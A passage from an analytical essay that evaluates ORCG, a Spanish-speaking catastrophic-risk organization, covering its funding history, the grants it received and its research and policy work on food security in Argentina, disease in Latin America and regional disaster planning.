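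Grilo also left out how hard the work would be in each country. On his figures, Argentina would be the better choice if ORCG were more than about 1.6 times as likely to succeed there as in Brazil. A shared language and a national plan open for revision could easily make that much difference. So Argentina was a defensible first choice even on Grilo's numbers, though mainly for practical reasons that neither ranking includes.

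His benchmark for a good use of money, 3.95 basis points per billion dollars, doesn't help much with the choice. By that standard, a $100,000 project in Argentina would be worth funding if it had about a 1 in 6,600 chance of protecting the food supply completely. Nobody can estimate odds that small, and an optimist could justify almost any project this way.

### The argument for a regional organization

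These choices rest on a more general argument that Latin America and Spain need their own organization, starting from the claim that some countries there have special advantages or vulnerabilities. The claim is plausible for food, with conditions. Argentina used about five million tonnes of fertilizer in 2020 and made less than half of it, so its harvests depend on trade continuing through a disaster. Mariana Antonietta, an Argentine crop researcher at ALLFED, also told the team that nobody had tested the crop models against experiments combining cold, low light and reduced rain. The claim is stronger for disease, because an outbreak that begins in Guatemala can spread anywhere. But the region as a whole is not unusually exposed. ORCG's staff cite an index of global catastrophic risk in which only Europe and North America do better.

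ORCG also gives neglect as a reason to work in Latin America, and adds that if a new team found so many opportunities in nine months, many more must remain. However, these were mostly openings that ORCG judged promising, and few had yet produced results. ORCG also says that the same reasoning applies to practically the whole world, so it supports working somewhere neglected but not Latin America in particular.

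How much anyone can do from Latin America depends on the risk. The region has had a treaty banning nuclear weapons since 1967, so its governments have no nuclear arsenals to restrain, and most of their useful work on nuclear winter is preparation. The companies that build the most advanced AI are mostly American and Chinese, so a ministry in Bogotá or Lima has little influence over them. Spain has more influence because it can vote on EU law. Neglect is therefore a good argument for ORCG's work on food and disease, but a fairly weak one for its work on AI policy in Latin America. A reviewer on Manifund had similar doubts about how much even very successful projects could achieve.

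The next part of the argument is that proposals have to fit local institutions, which is probably right but takes a lot of work. To decide whom to approach in Argentina, the team started with 110 offices in 18 ministries and narrowed them down to ten. Very little of that list would be useful elsewhere. Civil defence coordinates disaster work in Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, while Chile passed its first risk-management law only in 2021, and Ecuador still had none when ORCG reviewed the region. Most of these systems do have committees from national to local level, and the research on crops and nutrition can be reused across countries more easily than the contacts and legal analysis.

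Contacts are easier to reuse across risks within one country. An official who trusts ORCG on food might introduce it to a colleague who handles epidemics. But in 2023 ORCG worked on food in Argentina, disease in Guatemala and AI in Spain, so it had to build new relationships for each subject. The obvious alternative is to specialize by risk, as ALLFED does. ALLFED had already written plans for the United States and Australia, and it could have hired a local partner in Argentina. ORCG doesn't consider that option in its theory of change.

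The last part is a common language, which ORCG says opens up 20 countries and about 680 million people. But roughly 30% of those people are Brazilians, who speak Portuguese. ORCG explains in a footnote that it includes Brazil because of its cultural, historical, linguistic and geographical closeness and its enormous importance. Those are good reasons to work in Brazil, but they don't give it a common language with the other countries, and ORCG had left it out when choosing its first country. The population figure is also a poor measure of reach because ORCG aims its policy work at officials. A shared language makes it easier to write to them but doesn't make them more likely to reply.

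### Five steps to a policy

ORCG's main goal is for governments to adopt policies that prevent or soften global catastrophes. It describes five steps towards that goal but sets no measure of success for any of them, so the right-hand column below gives the kind of evidence an outsider could reasonably ask for.

| Step | What ORCG aims to do | What would show it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Use openings to put the subject in front of decision-makers | Officials raise it in their own documents or meetings |
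| Understanding | Teach officials what the risk is | Officials assess the risk correctly without ORCG's help |
| Formal policy | Get the risk and ORCG's proposals into laws, national plans or strategies | A government adopts a text that names the risk and makes an office responsible |
| Implementation | Follow up so that the policy leads to action | The office has a budget and staff, and has run an exercise or bought supplies |
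| Transfer | Encourage other countries to take similar measures | A second government adopts the policy and credits the first |

Meetings and workshops are weak evidence of progress, because a meeting shows only that ORCG gained access, and attendance at a workshop doesn't show that anyone learned anything. A foreword like La Ruffa's is much better evidence that a subject has reached an agenda, because a named official signed it. For formal policy, the most useful evidence would be successive drafts. If a proposal appears in the text after ORCG submitted it, in similar words, ORCG probably had some influence. Without the drafts, it is hard to rule out that officials had the same idea or took it from someone else.

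Most of the benefit comes late in the sequence. An unfunded written plan might help somewhat in a crisis, but a country that has tested cold-tolerant crops and agreed rules for rationing is far better prepared. The chance of getting that far falls quickly with each step. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, only about one attempt in 30 would complete all five. *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a cost-effectiveness study posted on the EA Forum, similarly rates advocacy for government response plans as possibly very cost-effective but difficult to assess.

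ORCG also publishes research to advance knowledge and to draw scientists and students in the region into the field. It hopes journal articles will make officials take it more seriously, too. This is plausible, but an article can succeed academically without officials noticing it, so publications shouldn't count as progress on the five steps.

Transferring policies between countries would do most to justify a regional organization, but it is in tension with the argument for local adaptation. If every proposal needs a close study of one country's institutions, ORCG would have to repeat much of the work in each place. Geography also limits transfer, since a plan built around Argentina's farmland and climate would be most useful to its temperate neighbours. JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) presented the first report to the EA Forum in *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an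 Abrupt Sunlight Reduction*. When a reader asked whether similar reports were on the way for other countries, Torres replied that it was "an idea for the future".

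## Raising money: the first appeals and the grants of 2023 and 2024

ORCG did not have the money to produce reports on more countries. When Riesgos Catastróficos Globales advertised for staff in December 2022, it asked donors for an additional $733,000 to cover all of 2023. By March 2023 it had enough money for only three more months.

The request came to about $61,000 a month. Early in 2023, Sevilla, who was acting as interim director, told potential donors that each $10,000 would keep the project going for another month. At that rate the new team started with roughly $30,000. Later appeals gave other figures:

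| Date | What ORCG told donors | Implied monthly budget |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | It needs $733,000 more for 2023 | $61,000 |
| Early 2023 | $10,000 buys one more month | $10,000 |
| May 2023 | It is seeking $186,000 for six months | $31,000 |
| May 2023 | $12,000 buys one more month on minimal expenses | $12,000 |
| August 2023 | It needs $87,000 for October to March | $14,500 |
| Later in 2023 | It has raised $95,000 for six more months | $15,800 |

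The drop from $61,000 to $10,000 is too big to be explained by economizing, so the founders must have abandoned the original plan. ORCG's job advertisement of February 2024 offered $2,000 a month for full-time work. At that rate, $14,500 pays seven people and leaves almost nothing for travel or fees, while $61,000 would pay thirty. The founders had presumably planned a larger team, better salaries or both. They may also have drawn up the plan when money was easier to find, since they published the request only a month after the collapse of the FTX exchange, whose charitable fund had paid for the essay contest.

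### From one gift to the next

At the start of May 2023 the board decided to continue the project for two more months, using donations from individuals that would last until July. The team had just applied to several grant programmes. In an update, Sevilla wrote that he was impressed the team had produced a 60-page report in two months. But he said the team relied heavily on the two board members to check its work, and he thought it had probably published some "mistakes and misconceptions".

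The Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team had also spent much of its first two months on training, with talks from the board and advisers, a reading group, an online course and a separate machine learning course. In hindsight, Sevilla thought the team had done too much training in April. The website had received about 1,000 visits since March, compared with more than 39,000 during the three months of the essay contest. But the team had begun to build relationships with officials in Argentina, which Sevilla considered the most important result so far.

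The grant applications failed, and in August Riesgos Catastróficos Globales told readers that only private donations were keeping it running. It said it would pause operations at the end of September without new money. It asked for $87,000, less than half of what it had sought in May for a period of the same length.

This appeal left out the weaknesses that Sevilla had listed three months earlier. He argued that the team could already influence policy through Argentina's national risk plan, that it was very productive, that no other Spanish-speaking organization produced this kind of research, and that it was developing talented people. The first argument was the strongest, because a named official had publicly confirmed Argentina's invitation. The team may well have been the only such organization, but that is better evidence of a lack of competition than of the quality of its work.

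ORCG later added a note that the August appeal had raised $95,000, enough for six more months. It planned to spend the time on the EU's negotiations over AI, on its contacts in Argentina and on a report about disaster management in Latin America. It still could not afford new projects, which it priced at $30,000 to $80,000 each.

These figures suggest that ORCG spent roughly $130,000 in 2023, less than a fifth of the original request. Seven months at $12,000, from March to September, come to $84,000, and half of the $95,000 covers the rest of the year. The estimate depends on Sevilla's own statements to donors. ORCG is legally a project of its fiscal sponsor, so it probably doesn't file its own American tax return, which would show its income.

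### The grants of 2023 and 2024

| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2023 | Private individuals | Not public | Keeping the first team going | None known |
| 2023 | Manifund | $32,500, reportedly | ORCG's work in general | None known |
| Later in 2023 | Donors to the August appeal | $95,000, possibly including the Manifund money | Six months of operations | None known |
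| 2024, reportedly March | Open Philanthropy | $110,000 | AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America | AI only |
| 2024 | Longview Philanthropy | Not public | Work on the EU's AI Act | Presumably AI only |
| October 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $212,510 over two years | The AI Risk Explorer website | That project only |
| Undated | Donors through Every.org | Not public | ORCG's work in general | None known |

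The two grants from Open Philanthropy are the best documented, since it published both amounts. The Manifund figure is less certain. The three grants total $355,010, of which $322,510 (91%) was for AI.

That percentage probably overstates the AI share of ORCG's whole income, because most of the money it leaves out was unrestricted. Including the $95,000 from the August appeal lowers the share to 77% if that sum contains the Manifund grant, which is already counted, and to 72% if it does not. Private gifts from earlier in 2023 would lower it further. They supported the team from the end of May to the end of September, which at $12,000 a month suggests about another $48,000. Longview's money would raise the share. A reasonable guess for the two years together is between two-thirds and 85%.

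ORCG ran on unrestricted money in 2023, but every institutional grant known from 2024 was for AI. Without the earmark, the $110,000 could have funded the whole organization for more than seven months at the rate it was spending by then. The AI Risk Explorer grant is large by ORCG's standards, but over two years it comes to about $8,900 a month for a single project.

Longview's contribution is the biggest gap in the table. ORCG acknowledges the support but gives no amount. Longview reported that in 2024 its Emerging Challenges Fund gave $733,000 to six European civil-society organizations for work on the EU's code of practice for AI models. The figure matches ORCG's 2022 request by coincidence. Longview did not name the six, so ORCG may not be among them. If it was, an equal share would be about $122,000, more than Open Philanthropy's first grant, but nothing suggests that the shares were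 equal. The money could also have come from one of Longview's private clients. According to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile of the fund for donors, many of Longview's grant recommendations are not public.

ORCG may have received other grants that these totals leave out, perhaps from the Long-Term Future Fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risks. A large one in 2023 is unlikely, since Sevilla told donors that August that the main applications had failed. ORCG's recap of 2024 names only Longview and Open Philanthropy as funders.

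### What the Manifund reviewer doubted

The smaller donors explained their grants much more fully than the large ones, mainly because of how Manifund works. When Manifund announced its regranting programme, it promised to publish the name of each regrantor and recipient, the size of the grant and the regrantor's reasons. Its founders complained that donors interested in the long-term future had no equivalent of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, and faced "a mass of opaque, hard-to-evaluate research orgs". ORCG was a fair example, since when a reader asked Sevilla early in 2023 whether anyone had evaluated the project independently, he answered with a link to the plan ORCG's own founders had written in 2021.

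Joel Becker was probably the reviewer who doubted that ORCG's projects addressed the main bottlenecks in AI and biology. ORCG addressed its reply to "Joel", and Becker is a Manifund regrantor. He has a background in economics and AI research and now works at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. The reviewer disclosed ties to both founders. He had worked a little with García, whom he found clear-thinking and "resistant to group-think", and he knew Sevilla more personally than professionally.

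In his comment on Manifund, he found it plausible that the projects could change policy and that other countries might copy the results, but he questioned how much safer this would make the world. He was more hopeful about training junior staff than about movement building, because Sevilla had a record as a mentor, and he asked what ORCG would look like if either became its main purpose.

ORCG answered him at length on Manifund. It said that in its best case, the Spanish-speaking countries with the best opportunities would include its main themes in their plans. It would also have a wide network of partners, stable finances and a Spanish-speaking risk community that understood longtermism. This does not answer the objection, because ORCG listed what it would have achieved without showing how far any risk would fall.

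ORCG could have made a better argument by focusing on food, the subject of its most advanced project. The reviewer had said the more important bottlenecks were in AI and biology. But if Argentina could feed several times its own population after a nuclear war, a working plan there might save a very large number of people, and few others were trying to get one written. ORCG mentioned the importance of Argentina and its neighbours for food security only near the end of its reply, and did not estimate how many lives were at stake.

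ORCG acknowledged that Sevilla and García, who both mentored the staff, had limited time, which left "little capacity to expand and grow". It also claimed that the essay contest had succeeded in finding new talent, although none of the prizewinners had joined the first team. ORCG told the reviewer that it was unclear whether it should prioritize community building over its other work.

Becker's profile lists no donations to ORCG. He had money to give, since he donated about $52,500 to other projects in roughly the same period, including $17,550 for coverage of China and AI and $10,000 for the expenses of Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group. The latter donation suggests he was open to funding small policy organizations outside the field's usual centres, so if he was the reviewer, ORCG's reply probably failed to persuade him.

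### Why Nuño Sempere supported it

Nuño Sempere, who founded the forecasting group Samotsvety, was more favourable. He had a regranting budget of $50,000 and, before deciding how to use it, was considering giving ORCG "a large chunk". His other ideas included work on the long-term future outside AI, grants to Spanish- and German-speaking communities, and projects whose appeal other funders could not understand. ORCG fitted all of these reasonably well.

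In his short published case, he called ORCG's direct work "somewhat valuable" and thought the organization could do a great deal to strengthen effective altruism in Spain and Latin America. He acknowledged that someone could argue the organization fell below the standard for funding, but he disagreed, without explaining why. In a later comment, apparently from near the end of 2023, he said he was still excited about its role in those communities and had been waiting to see whether he found anything more promising.

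Sempere's Manifund profile shows $40,550 in donations to nine projects since 2023. He could have given much of the reported $32,500, but the total alone doesn't show how much went to ORCG.

The two regrantors largely agreed on the facts. Both thought the projects had some value, and both were at least as interested in the people ORCG might train or attract. The reviewer compared ORCG with the most important unsolved problems in AI and biology, a test that very few small organizations would pass. Sempere was looking for the best use of $50,000, and ORCG looked better by that standard because $32,500 would keep the entire team at work for more than two months. Neither regrantor's reasons strongly support ORCG's theory of change, under which the benefit would come mainly from government policy.

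### Personal ties and other supporters

García Martínez later gave $250 to Sentinel, a team Sempere co-founded to watch for emerging catastrophes, and wrote that he reads its weekly briefings "religiously". The gift came more than a year after Sempere had explained his support for ORCG, so it can't have influenced that support. García Martínez's profile on the same site describes him as ORCG's current director, which settles part of the uncertainty about his position, and gives 2021 as the founding year.

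Funders in a field this small often know the people who apply to them. This is somewhat useful, because a regrantor who has worked with someone knows things that a written proposal would not reveal. It also gave ORCG an advantage over equally good groups whose founders were not known to funders. The reviewer's confidence was in Sevilla and García, and he had much less information about the seven people who would do most of the work.

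Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the Cambridge centre where Sevilla held an affiliation, was another early sympathizer. When Riesgos Catastróficos Globales gave a presentation in May 2023, five people marked themselves as attending on the event page, and Belfield was the only one from outside the organization. The actual audience may have been larger, because registration was through a separate form. A commenter on the March announcement by Sevilla and colleagues, possibly Belfield, said they would have supported the team "if I were a serious funder", which suggests they didn't expect to give money. There is no sign that Belfield gave any.

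The donation page *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG)* lists three donors, Tessa Alexanian, Niko McCarty and Matthijs Maas, without amounts. Alexanian wrote in *Join Tessa to support Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG)* that she decided to donate after reading the recap of 2023, which she thought showed the potential for more work on catastrophic risks in languages other than English. Her comment is some evidence that the yearly recaps brought in donations.

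### Why the large funders paid for AI

Open Philanthropy published very little reasoning for its $322,510 grant. On its page for AI Risk Explorer, it says that the project aims to improve AI policy decisions by giving officials and researchers good, accessible information, and that the grant falls within its focus area of risks from advanced AI. It does not explain why it chose a small Spanish-speaking organization to build the site, or say whether it considered funding ORCG's other work.

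Longview said more about its European grants, though not about ORCG in particular. It wanted to bring expertise to the people implementing the AI Act, and thought ordinary donors would easily see the value of that. It also wanted the groups it funded to have several sources of money, so that no single interest could be said to control them. Its fund could also pay quickly. All of these reasons favour an organization that is already taking part in a drafting process with a deadline.

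ORCG's other programmes were a poorer fit for Longview. Longview also funds work on nuclear weapons and biology, but its nuclear programme aims to prevent arms races and escalation, whereas ORCG's work in Argentina was about feeding people after a war. The unrestricted gifts of 2023 had let ORCG work on food, disease and AI together without fitting each project to a funder's categories. By November 2024, JorgeTorresC and colleagues were appealing for money for everything except AI, and in April 2025 ORCG gave itself a month to raise $55,000 for this non-AI work.

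## Research and policy work in Latin America: food, disease and disaster planning

ORCG struggled to fund its work, which was mainly about Latin America. By the end of 2024 it had written reports, articles and briefs on food after a loss of sunlight, biological risks and how governments plan for disasters. Some of the work on food reached senior Argentine officials, but I know of no government that adopted a proposal from any of these three areas.

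| Subject | What ORCG published | What officials received | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | A report and a journal article on Argentina; a policy brief for the region | The Argentina report, with an official's foreword, and a chapter for a commission's working manual | Nothing in Argentina's national plan |
| Disease | A report on Guatemala, a map of laboratories, a survey in nine countries and several short notes | No confirmed delivery; ORCG reports contact with Mexico's social security institute | Nothing known |
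| Disaster planning | A report on Latin America, in two editions | No confirmed delivery; ORCG reports contact with the OECD and United Nations bodies | Nothing known |

### How Argentina could feed itself

For *Seguridad alimentaria en Argentina* (2023), Riesgos Catastróficos Globales reviewed the literature, mapped the Argentine institutions that deal with food and emergencies, interviewed 11 people and modelled the food supply with ALLFED. Four interviewees were Argentine officials. Most of the others worked for ALLFED, and two of them, David Denkenberger and Morgan Rivers, also co-wrote the report, so the interviews add little independent support to the model.

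The main scenario is the one behind the country ranking, a nuclear war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot. Drawing on published climate studies, the team expected temperatures to fall by 7 to 15 °C, rainfall by 20 to 70% and the world's production of calories by 80 to 90%. Argentine harvests could shrink by up to 73%, and more than a million Argentines could starve if the country did nothing. The model then compares how many people Argentina could feed under different policies:

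| Situation | People Argentina could feed |
|---|---|
| Today, counting all crops, including those for animals and biofuel | More than 10 times its population |
| After the war, still making meat and biofuel as now | Barely its own population, with careful use of stocks |
| After the war, with those crops going to people | About 4 times its population |
| The same, with hardier crops, more farmland, greenhouses and industrial foods | 5 to 7 times its population |

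At the top of that range Argentina could feed almost 300 million people, most of them abroad.

Argentina turns crops containing about 15,000 kilocalories per person per day into meat and biofuel, roughly seven times what a person needs to eat. The team concluded that the simplest measure, halting the breeding of animals for meat, would free the most food. If so, the most useful preparation is probably to establish the legal power to do this and a way to compensate farmers. Halting breeding would also be the hardest measure to pass. Mariana Antonietta, the ALLFED crop researcher, told the team that the large cattle and grain producers have great influence in congress and the government.

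The more ambitious adaptations look optimistic. In the best case, farmers expand their cropland from about 37 million hectares to 72 million in three years. The team also recommended expanding simple greenhouses from 6,500 hectares to about 2.3 million in two years. Michael Hinge, an economist at ALLFED, warned in his interview that growing crops in greenhouses could triple their price and might be worthwhile only for fruit and vegetables. He added that some of the necessary technologies could take seven years to produce, while the climate effects would arrive within a year.

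Including seaweed is a clearer problem. The team recommended it only for disasters with less than 50 million tonnes of soot, and their literature review found that the sea off Argentina would be too cold for it above 40 million. But both scenarios with new foods assume 150 million tonnes and still include seaweed. The report doesn't make clear how much this inflates the totals.

There are smaller mistakes too. An appendix gives a 238% fall in the number of people Argentina could feed, although that number cannot fall by more than 100%. The summary of the interview with Silvia La Ruffa, the official who wrote the foreword, still contains a drafting note to confirm the name of an institute. Neither mistake changes the main finding, but both suggest that Sevilla was right to worry about how well the team's work was checked.

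Riesgos Catastróficos Globales made eight recommendations from this work. Four concern water supply, rationing, open trade and public communication. The other four concern food production, and prioritize diverting animal feed and the changes to farming over seaweed, fishing and industrial foods. The team also asked the government to set up a working group across departments to study the threat. This was a sensible first request, since it would cost little and make some part of the state responsible for the subject.

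### The chapter for Argentina's disaster plan

After the report, the team wrote a chapter on loss of sunlight for the national disaster plan for 2024–2030. According to JorgeTorresC and colleagues, the chapter went into the working manual of Technical Commission No. 7, which dealt with information and risk scenarios and was one of the 19 commissions drafting the plan. They list it as a "chapter proposal" and an internal government document. There is no public copy, so the claim relies on ORCG's own account, though La Ruffa's invitation makes it plausible.

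A commission's working manual is a separate document from the plan, so ORCG could truthfully tell donors that it had "supported the formulation" of the plan even if none of its text appeared in the final version.

Argentina changed government on 10 December 2023, four days before ORCG published this claim, and apparently never adopted a plan for 2024–2030. In April 2026 the security minister, Alejandra Monteoliva, instead approved a plan for 2025–2029 in the Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional's *Resolución 334/2026* (2026). Its preamble describes the 2018–2023 plan as the country's first and mentions no other before the new one.

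República Argentina's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (2026) does not include ORCG's chapter. It covers ten subjects: extreme weather, landslides, volcanoes, earthquakes, technological accidents, fires, droughts, communication and risk scenarios, resilient communities, and the economy. It does not mention nuclear winter, an abrupt loss of sunlight or ORCG. The closest it comes is in the volcano chapter, which lists ash remaining in the atmosphere as an indirect hazard but otherwise covers local damage and ash falling on towns, farms and aircraft routes. The plan also advises provinces to store food for people affected by eruptions and earthquakes, which is very different from preparing for a national harvest failure.

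The change of government is the most obvious explanation. Officials revised the draft to fit the new administration's restructuring of the state, merged subjects and cut the commissions from 19 to 10. The commission that had ORCG's chapter seems to have become part of a larger one that also handles communication and education.

However, the officials built on earlier work. Their reference list cites web pages consulted in October and November 2023, and the drought chapter reproduces a bulletin for December 2023. Part of the text therefore probably dates from around when ORCG says its own chapter went into the manual. Either that chapter never got beyond the manual or someone later removed it. The drafts would show which, but they are not public.

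The history of the drought commission suggests that adding a subject to the plan takes a current emergency and public agencies that already work on it. SINAGIR, the national risk-management system, created the commission in 2022, during three years of La Niña, a climate pattern that was drying out much of the country. Several public agencies had been monitoring drought together since 2018. The commission survived the cuts. ORCG had no current emergency and no public agency that already worked on its subject. Antonietta told the team in 2023 that neither scientists nor institutions in Argentina had considered a loss of sunlight.

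It is also unclear how much a chapter would have achieved. The plan's investment goal is for Argentina to have, by 2029, a financial structure for evaluating whether it can invest in projects that reduce risk. The government had already abolished the national emergency fund in 2024. Even without funding, a chapter could have given an interested official a reason to order a study or an exercise, and a later government could have built on it. Argentina has scheduled a mid-term report on the plan for 2026–2027, which gives an opening to anyone who still wants to raise the subject.

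### The exercise and the policy brief

ORCG continued its work on food in 2024 with a tabletop exercise on food security in Argentina after a loss of sunlight. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an imagined emergency. ORCG lists the exercise among its appearances at events but does not say who took part or what they learned. The participants were probably people interested in catastrophic risk, since a rehearsal by Argentine ministries would have been a major achievement that ORCG would surely have mentioned.

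The same year, ORCG published a policy brief, *Agricultural Resilience in Latin America*, which extended the argument from Argentina to the whole region. It describes how adapting food systems in time could save hundreds of millions of people from famine. ORCG called the brief "well-received" and said it was working to get the recommendations into the plans of various South American governments, but it did not name the governments or any official who had welcomed the recommendations.

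A regional brief costs much less than a report on each country, and it might interest an official who has never heard of the problem. But ORCG's reasoning about generic advice implies that a regional brief is less likely than a country report to get a policy adopted.

### Disease: Guatemala, laboratories and a regional survey

The 2023 report on Guatemala proposed ways to prevent and detect emerging infectious diseases, those that are new or spreading quickly. ORCG also made a video presentation and infographics about the report. In their recap of ORCG's work, JorgeTorresC and colleagues describe in some detail what happened to the food chapter in Argentina, but they name no Guatemalan ministry or official who asked for the disease report, received it or used it. The recap was meant to show donors what ORCG had achieved, so ORCG probably had little to report on this point.

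In 2023, ORCG also published a web article mapping the region's high-containment laboratories. Of the four biosafety levels, level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium behind tuberculosis, and level 4 is for the most dangerous ones, such as Ebola, which often have no reliable treatment. "Level 3+" is an informal name for a level 3 laboratory with extra precautions. ORCG's theory of change mentions three level 4 laboratories, but ORCG gives no other total there or in the recap.

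A map like this is useful because regulators can't inspect laboratories they don't know about, and neighbouring countries also have an interest in knowing where the laboratories are. Its value depends on whether someone keeps it up to date and whether health ministries already have the information. ORCG later recommended stronger regulation of high-containment laboratories in its report on Latin America, so the map at least informed its own work.

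In 2024 ORCG surveyed professionals in nine Latin American countries about their needs in biosafety (preventing accidents with dangerous microbes), biosecurity (preventing their theft and misuse) and public health. According to ORCG, respondents gave the highest priority to training programmes and stronger regulation. The main obstacles they reported were a lack of money, government support and continuing training. ORCG recommended training that teaches and tests specific skills, more international collaboration and more investment.

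ORCG's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, the questions or the names of the countries, so the results are hard to use. A ministry would learn much less from thirty volunteers from a professional association than from several hundred people chosen to represent the field, and offering training as an option in a questionnaire tends to make it look popular. The findings are believable but unsurprising, because people in most professions would like more training and money. The survey also measured what professionals want, which may not be what would prevent the most accidents.

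ORCG said the resulting report would be included in the Global Research Agenda for Evidence-Based Biosafety, an effort to identify which safety questions need research, and it took part in an event for the agenda in Buenos Aires. The report's inclusion was still only planned at the end of 2024, and would mean its use by researchers outside ORCG, not by a government. ORCG also claimed that the survey was helping to redirect effort and resources towards better pandemic management, but gave no example of anyone who had changed their spending. A paper on what training programmes should contain, based on the same needs, was on its way to a journal.

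ORCG's other biological work in 2024 consisted mostly of short notes on the World Health Organization's research priorities for pandemics, the case for better disease surveillance, and how a new North American trade agreement could affect pandemic preparedness in Mexico. ORCG was already working with AMexBio, the Mexican biosafety association. It also listed Mexico's social security institute, which runs a large network of hospitals, among the organizations it had dealt with that year, but did not say what they had discussed.

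### The argument of the Latin America report

ORCG's broadest work is *América Latina y los riesgos catastróficos globales*, which it calls its flagship report. The report covers Brazil and the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, and ORCG published it in Spanish and English.

ORCG starts from a standard view of disasters, in which the harm depends on the hazard, how many people and buildings are exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. It then adopts an account by Shahar Avin and colleagues, who break a global catastrophe down into the disruption of a critical system, a mechanism that spreads the disruption around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. A Latin American government can do little about a nuclear exchange between other countries or the way its effects spread, so ORCG concentrates on prevention and mitigation.

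It gives several reasons why governments neglect this work. Everyone benefits when one country reduces a global risk, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Voters reward visible results, but a prevention programme costs money now and may show none during a politician's term. People also tend to pay more attention to familiar dangers. In favour of prevention, ORCG cites an estimate that each dollar spent on preventing disasters saves four to seven dollars in response. This is a good argument for flood defences, but it is of little use for nuclear winter because there are no past cases from which to calculate the saving.

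The report makes 19 proposals. Six are general, such as adding global catastrophic risks to national risk assessments, reconsidering which risks those assessments prioritize, and finding ways to fund the work. Three concern AI. Five concern biology, including exercises for human-caused outbreaks and monitoring of drug-resistant microbes in the livestock industry. The last five concern a loss of sunlight, the first of which is to include it in national disaster plans, as ORCG was then trying to do in Argentina.

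### A reader's objection

A commenter on the EA Forum thought that ORCG's report strayed from its subject. In the commenter's view, ORCG defined global catastrophic risk so broadly that the term might include the 2008 financial crisis. The report narrowed this to AI, biological risks and loss of sunlight, but much of what followed was about science diplomacy, local disasters and insurance. The commenter could not see why the report included those topics but not war, extreme warming or other risks with cascading effects.

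The clearest example was the passage on insurance, where ORCG writes that cover against catastrophic risks is expensive and that public institutions are reluctant to buy it. It cites estimates that existing programmes left 60% of past losses from natural catastrophes uncovered, along with 85% from cyber incidents and 99% from infectious disease outbreaks. The commenter replied that if ORCG meant local disasters, people probably should buy more insurance, though cover can also encourage them to stay in dangerous places. If ORCG meant global catastrophes, the commenter said, no current insurance system could survive the losses.

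I think the commenter was right. ORCG's figures cover losses that leave most of the world economy intact, and an insurer can pay for an earthquake in Chile only because the rest of its customers are unharmed. The commenter also mentioned insurance for research on dangerous pathogens, which would have suited ORCG's interest in laboratories much better. It would give a laboratory a financial reason to prevent accidents.

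The wider objection is only partly right. Governments in the region handle most emergencies through a single disaster system, so strengthening it could also help in a catastrophe. The Spanish officials whom the founders interviewed in 2021 preferred general plans for much the same reason. But ordinary plans often depend on outside help, such as imported food, foreign rescue teams and international loans, which might all fail together if every country were in trouble at once. To defend its approach, ORCG would have had to show which ordinary preparations would still work without that help.

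The commenter also questioned ORCG's use of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano whose 1815 eruption caused a "year without summer". The commenter said the eruption killed no more than 250,000 people, while the droughts and famines linked to the El Niño of 1876–79 killed 30 to 50 million, including many in north-eastern Brazil. This is a good reason to include the El Niño famines in a history of the region, but a weaker objection to using Tambora as an example. The eruption cooled the world by only a degree or two, and the severe nuclear case in the Argentina report involves several times as much cooling.

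The most damaging criticism was that the assessment barely covered Brazil and Mexico, which have more than half of Latin America's people and most of its economy. The commenter found no Brazilian policies in the appendix of existing initiatives. These omissions are a serious gap for an organization that counts Brazil as part of its region. The commenter also wanted an assessment of how much each state could afford and carry out, and noted that an estimate of the region's yearly disaster losses came from 2002.

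ORCG does not seem to have responded publicly. The definition and the passage on insurance appear in both the Spanish and English editions. ORCG described the 2024 edition as updated, but the only change it specified was a new prologue.

### The prologue, the press and international partners

The prologue was by Ernesto Zedillo, president of Mexico from 1994 to 2000 and a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. His support was valuable to a small organization with few well-known people, and it may have helped ORCG get meetings. But Zedillo no longer held office, so his prologue is weaker evidence of a government's intentions than La Ruffa's foreword.

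ORCG said the new edition had brought it significant media attention, but of the four items it listed for the year, only one, in the newspaper *El Heraldo*, was clearly about the report. *El Tiempo*, a major Colombian newspaper, interviewed García about AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The global development section of *El País*, in Spain, ran an opinion article on preparing for the next catastrophe. The fourth item was a note about a colloquium. This is respectable coverage for a team of about seven people.

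García and some of the team took part in the colloquium at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), one of the largest universities in Latin America. ORCG also contributed to a webinar by UNAM's chemistry institute on the response to Covid-19 and preparation for later emergencies. One of ORCG's aims was to find researchers and students, and these events could help with that, but it reported no joint study or course. It was still discussing possible projects for 2025 with some partner institutions.

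ORCG had worked on international policy since its first year. In 2023 it helped the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, respond to United Nations policy briefs on future generations and on an emergency platform for complex global shocks. JorgeTorresC and colleagues also report collaborating with the regional arms of the UN disaster-reduction office and the UN's economic commission for Latin America. Responding to a consultation is an easy way to put a proposal in front of officials, but many organizations do it, and ORCG did not identify any changes the UN made as a result.

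ORCG's most practical project in this area was a handbook, still in development at the end of 2024, to help governments apply the OECD's framework on emerging critical risks. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that sets standards for its members. Governments already had some reason to apply the framework, so helping them do so would be easier than persuading them to take up a new subject. ORCG did not say whether the OECD had asked for the handbook or agreed to use it. Only four Latin American countries (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) belong to the OECD, so they would have been the natural places to try the handbook first.

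## Research and policy work on artificial intelligence in Spain and the European Union

ORCG had to persuade Latin American governments to take up subjects they were mostly not working on, but on AI it could join an EU negotiation already under way. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, a law covering AI in every sector except the military. By 2023 the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, were negotiating its final wording in closed talks known as trilogues.

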